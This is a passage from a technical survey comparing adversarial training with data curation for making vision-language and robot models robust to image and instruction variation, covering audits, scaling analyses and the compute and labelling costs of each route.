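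The two sets on the right consist of renderings, so the adversarially trained encoders might be failing because of the artificial look rather than the viewpoint. Real photographs of objects in unusual poses suggest that pose matters as well. Under a looser rule for matching names, the original CLIP lost 7.5 points between ordinary and unusual poses, FARE lost 13.0 and TeCoA lost 17.3.

It is less clear that the attacks caused the damage. Unlike the original, TeCoA and FARE were also fine-tuned on ImageNet, which Xing and colleagues found can lower accuracy on other data even without attacks. Comparing them with an encoder fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images would separate the two causes. ΔCLIP, from Wang and colleagues, beat the original CLIP, a smaller model, on clean sketches, so adversarial training doesn't have to weaken a model against every other variation.

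The viewpoint-tuned encoder's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because its training data included IM3D and probably the objects in ImageNet-V+. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison between the original CLIP and the two adversarially trained encoders. Ruan and colleagues also didn't test transfer in the other direction, from viewpoint tuning to pixel attacks, though nothing in the viewpoint-tuned encoder's training would be expected to stop such an attack.

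### The 2026 audit of natural variation

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, released in April 2026, audited 22 models on a different set of variations. The models included ordinary CLIP, SigLIP2, BLIP2 and six adversarially trained CLIP encoders (four FARE and two TeCoA). The audit used three kinds of difficult image:

- Typographic attacks: misleading words on or in the picture, such as a label reading "dog" on a cat. One of the test sets, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with a physical label attached.
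- Photographs from ImageNet-A.
- Language-induced images: pictures of ten kinds of animal from an image generator. A genetic algorithm rewrote the generator's prompts over eight generations to make a classifier fail, producing scenes such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day.

The adversarially trained encoders scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below ordinary CLIP on both. The researchers conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable to natural variation. Wang and colleagues also measured large losses for TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet-A. The typographic result also fits the theory, because a printed label changes the pixels beneath it by far more than $\varepsilon$.

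Ordinary CLIP had a weakness too, with only 38.3% accuracy on the language-induced images. SigLIP2 did best overall, which the researchers tentatively attribute to more diverse training data. But SigLIP2 was also trained with a different loss from CLIP, so the audit can't separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. The comparison on questions about images is even less controlled, because the SigLIP2 encoder was part of PaLiGemma2, a VLM with a modern language model, while the CLIP encoders fed a much older type of question-answering network.

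The audit also suggests why one repair doesn't fix everything. In CLIP, certain attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) responded strongly to the written words in typographic images. The researchers found no such heads for ImageNet-A or the language-induced images, where the failures seemed to be spread through the network. If different variations cause errors through different parts of the model, correcting one part may not fix the errors that come from others. The researchers recommend more diverse and difficult training data, removing harmful attention heads, and a contrastive form of adversarial training, but they did not train a model to test any of these.

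### Data, model size and six kinds of alteration

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models to see which features go with robustness across many variations. They tested the models on six kinds of alteration: random colour changes, overlaid circles, overlaid polygons, objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds, ordinary corruptions, and ImageNet-R's artistic renditions. Some of the models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, match images with text, but many are plain image classifiers.

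Their measure is the attack success rate. Let $S$ be the images that a classifier $C$ gets right before alteration $A$. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[C(A(x))\ne y\big]$$

If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the alteration makes it fail on 200 of those 800, the rate is 25%. A lower rate is better. Despite the name, none of the alterations uses the model's gradients, so the results don't cover adversarial perturbations in the sense used in earlier sections.

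Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the rate over the six kinds and fitted this average separately to the number of training images and the number of parameters. Ten times as many images was associated with a rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower.

These two figures overlap, because larger models usually have more training data. The correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. Fitting both at once gives

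$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

so at a fixed model size, ten times as much data goes with an improvement of only about half a point. The fits imply that a model with ten times the data was typically about 1.6 times as large, and this difference in size accounts for about 2.7 of the original 3.2 points.

More data can help more than the joint formula predicts. The formula was fitted to 36 models that differ in architecture, loss and data quality, and it ignores these differences. Two versions of BEiTv2 with the same architecture and size allow a closer comparison. Adding the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K to the fine-tuning lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, about ten times the predicted improvement. The gain was uneven across variations. The rate for objects on a noisy background fell from 61.1% to 23.9%, while the rate for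 colour changes barely moved (4.1% to 4.0%).

The parameter counts are also imperfect because, for CLIP, they include the text encoder. ViT-L/14 is therefore counted as having 428 million parameters, although its image encoder has only about 304 million.

DINOv2, a later version of DINO, shows how much the kind of data and training can matter. Its largest version had the lowest rate of all, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images. The large SigLIP models trained on 22 billion, about 155 times as many. Zimmerli and colleagues say SigLIP nearly matches DINOv2, but this overstates its results for some alterations. With overlaid circles, the large SigLIP2 model had a rate of 35.9%, compared with 13.4% for DINOv2.

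They credit DINOv2's success to careful data selection. The comparison doesn't isolate that factor, since DINOv2 has a different training objective from CLIP. DINOv2 also needs a classifier trained on ImageNet, whereas CLIP classified the same images zero-shot, which may have left CLIP with less margin for error.

Results for individual alterations are consistent with the view that training data mainly improves robustness to the kinds of alterations it contains. As training data increased, performance improved much more steeply on artistic renditions than on corruptions such as noise and blur. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large web collections include artwork but few corrupted images.

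Filtering training data can also reduce the range of images it covers. One CLIP ViT-L/14 model was trained on two billion pairs filtered for quality (DFN-2B), and another on 2.5 billion pairs selected in a different way (MetaCLIP). The quality-filtered model failed less often than the other when faint circles were drawn over the image (15.0% against 18.8%), but more often when the circles were most opaque (87.7% against 77.3%). The filter may have discarded pictures of partly hidden objects, although nobody examined the data to check this.

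### New shapes but not new colours

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested how far the benefit of added data extends. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, which is not a VLM, with a pattern of coloured triangles over half of its training images. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the masks don't depend on the model's current weights, so it is a data-centric method by the definitions used here.

The benefit carried over to other shapes. With masks of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons, the original network had attack success rates of 38.7% and 46.8%, while all the fine-tuned versions stayed below 16%. They were also robust to rotated masks and to different numbers of polygons. In a test with ten easy classes, hexagons at twice the training opacity reduced the original network's accuracy to 26.2%. The fine-tuned network reached 87.2%, not far below the 93.3% average of six human participants.

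Robustness did not carry over well to new colours. The network trained on one colour scheme failed more often on two others. Adding a second scheme to the training helped with that scheme and somewhat with a third. The network trained on randomly varied shapes and two colour schemes did best on masks that were new in every respect.

A new shape can change as many pixels as a new colour, so distance in pixels does not predict which variations the added data will cover. Coverage seems to depend on whether the network has learned to ignore the property that changed. Developers can therefore extend coverage by varying several properties of the training examples at once, but they may need to test which properties the model still relies on.

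### Training against several variations at once

If robustness seldom carries over, the obvious response is to train against many variations together. The most detailed experiments on this use robot models. *LIBERO-Plus* found that models trained on more diverse data tended to be more robust to several kinds of change, but it compared already trained models that also differed in other ways.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, ran a more controlled test on the robot model π0. They measured its success on simulated tasks under 17 changes to the images, the instructions, the surroundings and the robot's own movements. Their method combines two additions to the loss. One trains the model against the most harmful small errors in its movements, and the other requires the same movement when the input changes but the task doesn't. For the second, the method must decide which input change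 $i$ to train on at step $n$. It chooses the one with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ is how much that change currently raises the loss and $n_i$ is how often training has used it. The first term favours the most harmful changes, and the second makes sure that the method keeps trying the rarely used ones.

The table shows success rates under four of the changes and the average over all 17:

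| Training | Dead pixels | Rotated image | Irrelevant objects | Rephrased sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 20.8 | 73.3 | 93.1 | 84.7 | 62.6 |
| Random input changes | 54.5 | 85.9 | 80.8 | 72.3 | 61.8 |
| Movement errors only | 40.8 | 64.1 | 91.2 | 84.0 | 64.8 |
| Input changes only | 90.8 | 94.0 | 89.9 | 82.3 | 71.7 |
| Both, without the adaptive choice | 78.5 | 70.7 | 91.2 | 83.6 | 69.3 |
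| Full method | 93.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 76.6 |

Training on randomly chosen changes, the data-centric version, made the model better at handling damaged images but worse at handling instructions and irrelevant objects, so its average score fell slightly. The full method improved on the untreated model under all 17 changes and lost only half a point on unaltered inputs. Interference between changes is therefore avoidable, and here the training method prevented it.

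Some benefits also carried over between kinds of variation. Training only on movement errors doubled success with dead pixels, though it made the model worse with rotated images. BYOVLA, an existing defence that edits distracting regions out of the camera image, gained 4.0 points on average under visual changes and nothing measurable elsewhere. Most of the changes in the test also appeared in training, so the 14-point average gain mainly shows that one model can cover many known variations. Success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8% under an outside force on the robot, which training did not include.

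Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, kept the usual loss and changed the order of the data. They first trained OpenVLA on altered instructions, then on altered images, making both gradually more difficult, and finished with clean examples. They compared this with mixing everything together, and held some alterations out of training:

| Training | Text changes, trained | Text changes, held out | Image changes, trained | Image changes, held out |
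|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Everything mixed | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| Staged, without the clean finish | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
| Staged | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

Robustness carried over to new text changes, with a gain of 11 points, but not to new image changes. The image result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the held-out image changes were time-varying versions of familiar kinds of noise. They had also lowered the untreated model's score by less than 2 points, which left almost no room for improvement.

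Making the noise stronger was enough to remove nearly all the benefit of the staged training. Under the much heavier Gaussian noise from Guo and colleagues' tests, the staged OpenVLA succeeded in 1.0% of attempts, about the same as the model without that training (0.8%), while OpenVLA trained with RobustVLA reached 60.9%.

Measurements by Xie and colleagues give only limited support to their explanation that staged training has an advantage because clean and altered examples conflict. If $g_c$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of the loss on clean and altered examples, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the clean ones changes the loss on the altered ones by about $-\eta\, g_c \cdot g_a$, so the two conflict only if $g_c \cdot g_a$ is negative. In the untreated OpenVLA, the cosine between the gradients was 0.09 for altered text and 0.51 for altered images, so training on clean examples helped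 slightly with altered text and more with altered images. Mixed training also achieved most of the gain on the alterations it included. Finishing on clean examples may matter more than keeping the variations apart, since staged training without that finish did worse than mixed training on all four measures.

For VLMs that answer questions, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 16 kinds of image damage, including blur, compression, darkness, graffiti and watermarks, often several in one image and at random strengths. The model first writes down which kinds of damage it detects and how strong they are, then describes their effect, reasons about what the undamaged image would show, and answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for identifying the damage correctly:

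$$r = \sum_{i,j}\begin{cases}1-|s_i-s_j^*| & \text{if the predicted and true types match}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is a predicted strength and $s_j^*$ a true one. Unlike a consistency loss, this reward requires the model to notice the variation instead of ignoring it.

Tang and colleagues report that their model outperformed every model they compared it with on R-Bench, a benchmark of realistic image damage, and had smaller drops in performance when damage was added to the images in three general benchmarks. Training on a wide mixture of distortions therefore seems workable. But we can't tell from an overall score whether training on one kind of damage interferes with robustness to another, and the 16 kinds in the mixture don't include new viewpoints, reworded questions or perturbations computed against the model.

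## What each route costs

Adding attacks to training increases the compute needed for every run, while the rendering, labelling or filtering needed to build a dataset is mostly done once. A full comparison also has to include the accuracy a model loses on unaltered inputs, the compute it needs for each answer, and how much of the work a developer can reuse on the next model.

### Counting passes in adversarial training

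An ordinary training update runs an image forward through the network once and then backward once to compute gradients. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. If a clean update costs $c$, an update with $k$ attack steps therefore costs about

$$c_k \approx (k+1)\,c$$

Counting each attack step as a full clean update overstates the compute somewhat. The arithmetic in a clean update is split about equally among the forward pass, the gradients for each layer's inputs, and the gradients for the weights. An attack changes pixels, not weights, so it needs only the first two. Code that skips the weight gradients reduces the total to $(1+2k/3)\,c$, where $c$ is the compute for a clean update and $k$ is the number of attack steps. With ten steps, that is about 7.7 times a clean update instead of 11.

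Image size matters as well. The cost of a Vision Transformer is roughly proportional to the number of patches, so halving an image's width cuts the cost to a quarter. The table applies this to ΔCLIP's three training stages, taking a clean update at 224 pixels as 1. These are estimates, not measurements:

| Stage | Cost per image, no attacks | Cost per image, attacked | Images | Total, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
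| 112 pixels, 2 steps | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5.12 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 224 pixels, 3 steps | 1 | 4 | 512 million | 2.0 billion |
| 336 pixels, 4 steps | 2.25 | 11.25 | 128 million | 1.4 billion |

The total is about 7.3 billion, compared with 2.1 billion for the same schedule without attacks. The attacks multiply the compute by about 3.5, or by 2.7 if the code skips the unneeded gradients. Wang and colleagues write that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute. That would fit five to ten attack steps, but ΔCLIP uses only two to four. Using small images saves even more, so the whole attacked run takes only about 1.3 times as much compute as training on the same number of clean images at 224 pixels.

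The estimate leaves out the training of the text encoder, which Wang and colleagues did beforehand on clean data with the same schedule. This was probably a full clean run, because CLIP's loss also needs an image encoder. Including it would bring the total to about 4.5 times the compute of one clean run.

The final model took about four days to train on a TPU v4-512 pod. The pod has 512 cores, two per chip, so this is about 25,000 chip hours. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 took another day and a half on 32 A5000 GPUs, or about 1,150 GPU hours.

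### Fine-tuning on the same scale

The same unit gives a rough comparison with fine-tuning:

| Training | Image encoder | Equivalent clean updates |
|---|---|---|
| Omniview-Tuning | ViT-L/14 | 7 million |
| FARE: two passes through ImageNet, ten attack steps | ViT-L/14 | 29 million |
| ΔCLIP | ViT-H/14 | 7.3 billion |

ΔCLIP took about 250 times as many equivalent updates as FARE, and each update took about twice as much compute because its encoder is larger. But FARE starts from a CLIP model that is already trained. For an organisation that was going to pretrain its own CLIP anyway, ΔCLIP adds only the compute for the attacks.

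For Omniview-Tuning, Ruan and colleagues trained the ViT-L/14 model on 20,000 batches of 256 images, or about 5.1 million in total. Finding the views furthest from each object's centre also takes one forward pass over MVCap's 4.6 million images, which uses about as much compute as training on another 1.5 million images.

VIAT, the earlier method that renders new hard views, took around 400 GPU hours to tune a ResNet-50 on 1,000 objects. At that rate, MVCap's 95,000 objects would take about 38,000 GPU hours. Omniview-Tuning avoids that computation by using existing images.

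Some methods, such as NoisyRollout and R-Adapt, add almost no compute to training. A training-centric method needs a lot of extra compute mainly when it has to search for a new perturbation at every update.

### The price in clean accuracy

Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by $L$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $G$ points. If a share $q$ of a model's inputs are attacked, the defence raises overall accuracy only when

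$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The results of Wang and colleagues make it possible to calculate this break-even share for each defence. The table compares the defended models with the original CLIP ViT-L/14, taking its accuracy under attack as zero. All attacks are at 4/255:

| Test | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 12% | 1% |
| ObjectNet | 69% | 72% | 12% |

On ObjectNet, FARE lowers clean accuracy from 68.9% to 43.9% and raises accuracy under attack only to 9.7%. Almost three quarters of the images would have to be attacked before its overall accuracy exceeded the original model's. The trade-off looks much better for the two fine-tuned models on ImageNet, but they were trained on it. ΔCLIP needs the smallest share of attacked images to break even on both tests, although its larger encoder helps.

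This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An attacker chooses when the model fails and sometimes which wrong answer it gives, so one successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes. A developer who expects few but very harmful attacks could reasonably accept a defence that lowers average accuracy.

The tradeoff from a larger training $\varepsilon$ also varies widely between datasets. When FARE's training $\varepsilon$ rises from 2/255 to 4/255, ImageNet accuracy falls by 3.7 points on clean images and rises by 18.0 points under attack. On ObjectNet, clean accuracy falls by 9.5 points and accuracy under attack rises by only 5.0.

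New data can lower clean accuracy too, as MVCap did when Ruan and colleagues used it with CLIP's usual loss.

### Rendering, captioning and human labour

Building MVCap took little human labour, because Ruan and colleagues used existing 3D models and videos and had a VLM write the captions.

Questions that people write to fool a model need far more labour. AdVQA has 46,807 questions, each of which took an average of 5.3 attempts and has ten reference answers. If an attempt takes one minute and an answer 15 seconds, a question takes about eight minutes and the whole set about 6,100 hours, not counting the checks in between. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that is about $2 a question and $91,000 in total. The 10,000 questions used for fine-tuning would have cost about $20,000, and they raised scores on AdVQA's own test by 6 to 7.5 points.

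As models improve, annotators need more attempts to find a failure. If a model fails on a share $f$ of the questions they try, they need $1/f$ attempts on average, which is two when the model fails half the time and 20 when it fails 5% of the time. When models write the questions, as in *NaturalBench*, people only have to check them.

A small amount of human labelling can also yield a large set of images when it is used to train a classifier. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted 19,000 images by hand, which would take about 26 hours at five seconds an image. Classifiers trained on those labels then found 16 million renditions. The classifiers could find only images that were already on the web, so they could not have supplied views from below that nobody had photographed.

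### What curation can do with the same training compute

Curation means selecting, rebalancing and supplementing existing data. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how much curation can improve a VLM with the same architecture, training recipe and number of training tokens. They work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result.

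They started from 10 million examples in MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection of questions and instructions about images. They removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the proportions of the different kinds of data, and added synthetic examples, some of them designed for particular skills. They then trained models on 25 billion tokens of either the original or the curated data, three times each. These are average accuracies for the 2-billion-parameter model:

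| Benchmarks | Original data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| 11 whose task formats informed the curation | 55.1 | 70.5 |
| The same 11, without four on locating objects | 68.8 | 73.6 |
| 9 not used to design the curation | 52.2 | 59.4 |

The last row best measures general improvement, and its 7.2-point gain is substantial. The 11.7-point gain over all 20 benchmarks depends heavily on the four tests of locating objects, a skill that models learned poorly from the original data. With curated data, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 61.9%, compared with 54.7% for a model four times its size trained on the original data.

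None of this measures robustness to input variation, because the benchmarks do not compare a model's accuracy on the same inputs before and after those inputs are changed. Joshi and colleagues use "robustness" to mean stability across context lengths, the amount of text and image data a model processes at once. They also found that results varied less between training runs, which could save a developer some repeat runs. On their nine-part benchmark, the average standard deviation fell from 2.47 to 0.82 points. Most of that drop came from the part on locating objects, without which the average fell only from about 1.0 to 0.7.

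The comparison holds training compute equal but leaves out the compute used for curation, which could be large. Generating one token with a model of $P$ parameters takes about $2P$ operations, while training a model of $N$ parameters on that token takes about $6N$. Generating a token with a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes slightly more compute than training a 2-billion-parameter model on it once. Filtering takes less compute per example, but the filter also has to process the examples it discards. Curation compute matters less if many models train on the curated data, as they did in this study.

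### Filtering or mixing

For CLIP, filtering works very well. Gadre and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget of 1.28 billion samples, on the full collection or on smaller parts of it:

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | Shifted versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 37.8 |
| Random 10% | 128 million | 42.6 | 35.0 |
| Random 1% | 12.8 million | 13.5 | 11.8 |
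| Best 10% by CLIP score | 128 million | 54.3 | 44.0 |
| Best 30% by CLIP score | 384 million | 57.8 | 46.6 |

The CLIP score is the similarity between an image and its caption, as computed by an existing CLIP model. Training on only the 30% of pairs with the highest scores raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 8.8 points, with no extra training compute. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 11.9 points, so the model became more accurate overall, but the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to the shifted sets did not shrink.

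Training on the top-scoring 10% of pairs gave worse results than training on the top 30%. For the same amount of training, the model sees each pair in the smaller set about ten times and each pair in the larger set three or four times. Goyal (2024) argues in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that high-quality data becomes less useful as it is repeated, so the right amount of filtering depends on the compute available, and a set filtered for a short run may be too small for a longer one.

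For VLMs that write answers, the proportions of different kinds of data seem to matter more than filtering. For *DataComp-VLM*, Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) gathered 160 datasets containing 6 trillion tokens of captions, documents, plain text and instructions. They tested ways of filtering and mixing the data on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that mixing, not filtering, is the key to a good training set. Models trained on mixtures with more instructions improved faster with scale than models trained on mixtures with more captions.

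The two findings do not necessarily conflict. Gadre and colleagues filtered raw web pairs, many of which are nearly useless, whereas Farina and colleagues drew on published datasets, whose creators had often already removed the worst examples.

The best mixture brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 63.6% after 200 billion tokens, 5.4 points more than FineVision, the best earlier open dataset. The advantage was much smaller for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, which scored 51.7% against 50.6%. On reading text and charts, the smaller model scored 45.8%, against 51.9% for the FineVision model, according to its model card, mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*. A model with a better average can therefore be worse at the skill a user needs.

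The model card lists about 640 H100 hours for that training run. Finding the mixture took many runs. EuroHPC JU's *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)* records an award of 82,500 node hours on the Leonardo supercomputer for the project. Each node has four A100 GPUs, so the award covered up to 330,000 GPU hours. The project may not have used the full award, and it also had to build its evaluation tools, but the search clearly took far more compute than training any one small model.

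Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleMix*, offer a cheaper search. They adjust the share of one category at a time on short training runs. Within each category, they divide the tokens among datasets using quality and difficulty scores, which a language model assigns after reading 150 examples from each dataset. They compared the resulting mixture with pooling all the filtered data in proportion to its size:

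| Training tokens | Pooled | Searched mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| 5 billion | 58.2 | 60.2 |
| 10 billion | 59.7 | 61.1 |

The searched mixture needed only half the tokens to match or beat pooling, but the search can use more compute than it saves. For example, testing four possible shares for each of five categories would take 20 runs, or 50 billion tokens at 2.5 billion each. That is not worthwhile for a single 10-billion-token run, but it is if a much larger model can use the same mixture.

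### Compute at use

Most of these methods don't change the compute needed to produce an answer. LoRA additions can be merged into the original weights, and an adversarially trained encoder runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. But ΔCLIP's encoder is larger and processes larger images, so using it in place of a ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels would raise the encoder's compute per image almost fivefold.

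Test-time methods can require much more compute. Running a robot model on three paraphrases at every step roughly triples its compute. The consistency method of Chou and colleagues goes further by training the model on each question before it answers. A developer who expects millions of questions would probably do better to train the model once.

Training on curated data can reduce the compute a model uses to answer. The models that Joshi and colleagues trained on curated data wrote shorter answers, which cut the estimated compute for writing them by 44% at 1 billion parameters, 24% at 2 billion and 45% at 4 billion. The estimate leaves out the compute for processing the image, so the percentage saved on the whole task is smaller. The 2-billion-parameter model's answers averaged roughly 60 tokens before curation and 45 after, while a single image can take up more than 3,000. The percentage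 of time saved on the whole task may be larger than the percentage of compute saved, since models write tokens one at a time but process an image's tokens together.

### Reusing the work

A dataset can be reused across architectures. Ruan and colleagues used MVCap to tune versions of OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, BLIP and OpenAI's CLIP. They had to repeat the training for each model but could keep the same images and captions. A mixture may also transfer to other models. Xie and colleagues found theirs using a 4-billion-parameter model and applied it unchanged to a 32-billion-parameter one.

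Developers can connect an adversarially trained encoder such as ΔCLIP to different language models, but they have to repeat the adversarial training if they switch to another encoder, such as SigLIP-2 in Qwen3-VL.

Data loses value too, especially questions collected to fool one model. Web photographs and renderings of objects should stay useful longer, since their value does not depend on one model's mistakes.

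If preparing a dataset costs $D$, and one ordinary training run costs $T$, then training $n$ models on it costs $D+nT$. Adversarial training of the same models costs about $n(k+1)T$. The dataset is cheaper when

$$D < nkT$$

At $2 per GPU hour, the estimated $20,000 for AdVQA's 10,000 fine-tuning questions would pay for 10,000 GPU hours. Adversarial training with two attack steps would cost more than the questions only if ordinary training of all the models took more than 5,000 GPU hours. Many fine-tuning projects are smaller than that, so adversarial training would cost them less. The two methods have different benefits, though, since adversarial training teaches a model to resist small pixel changes and the questions teach it skills such as counting.
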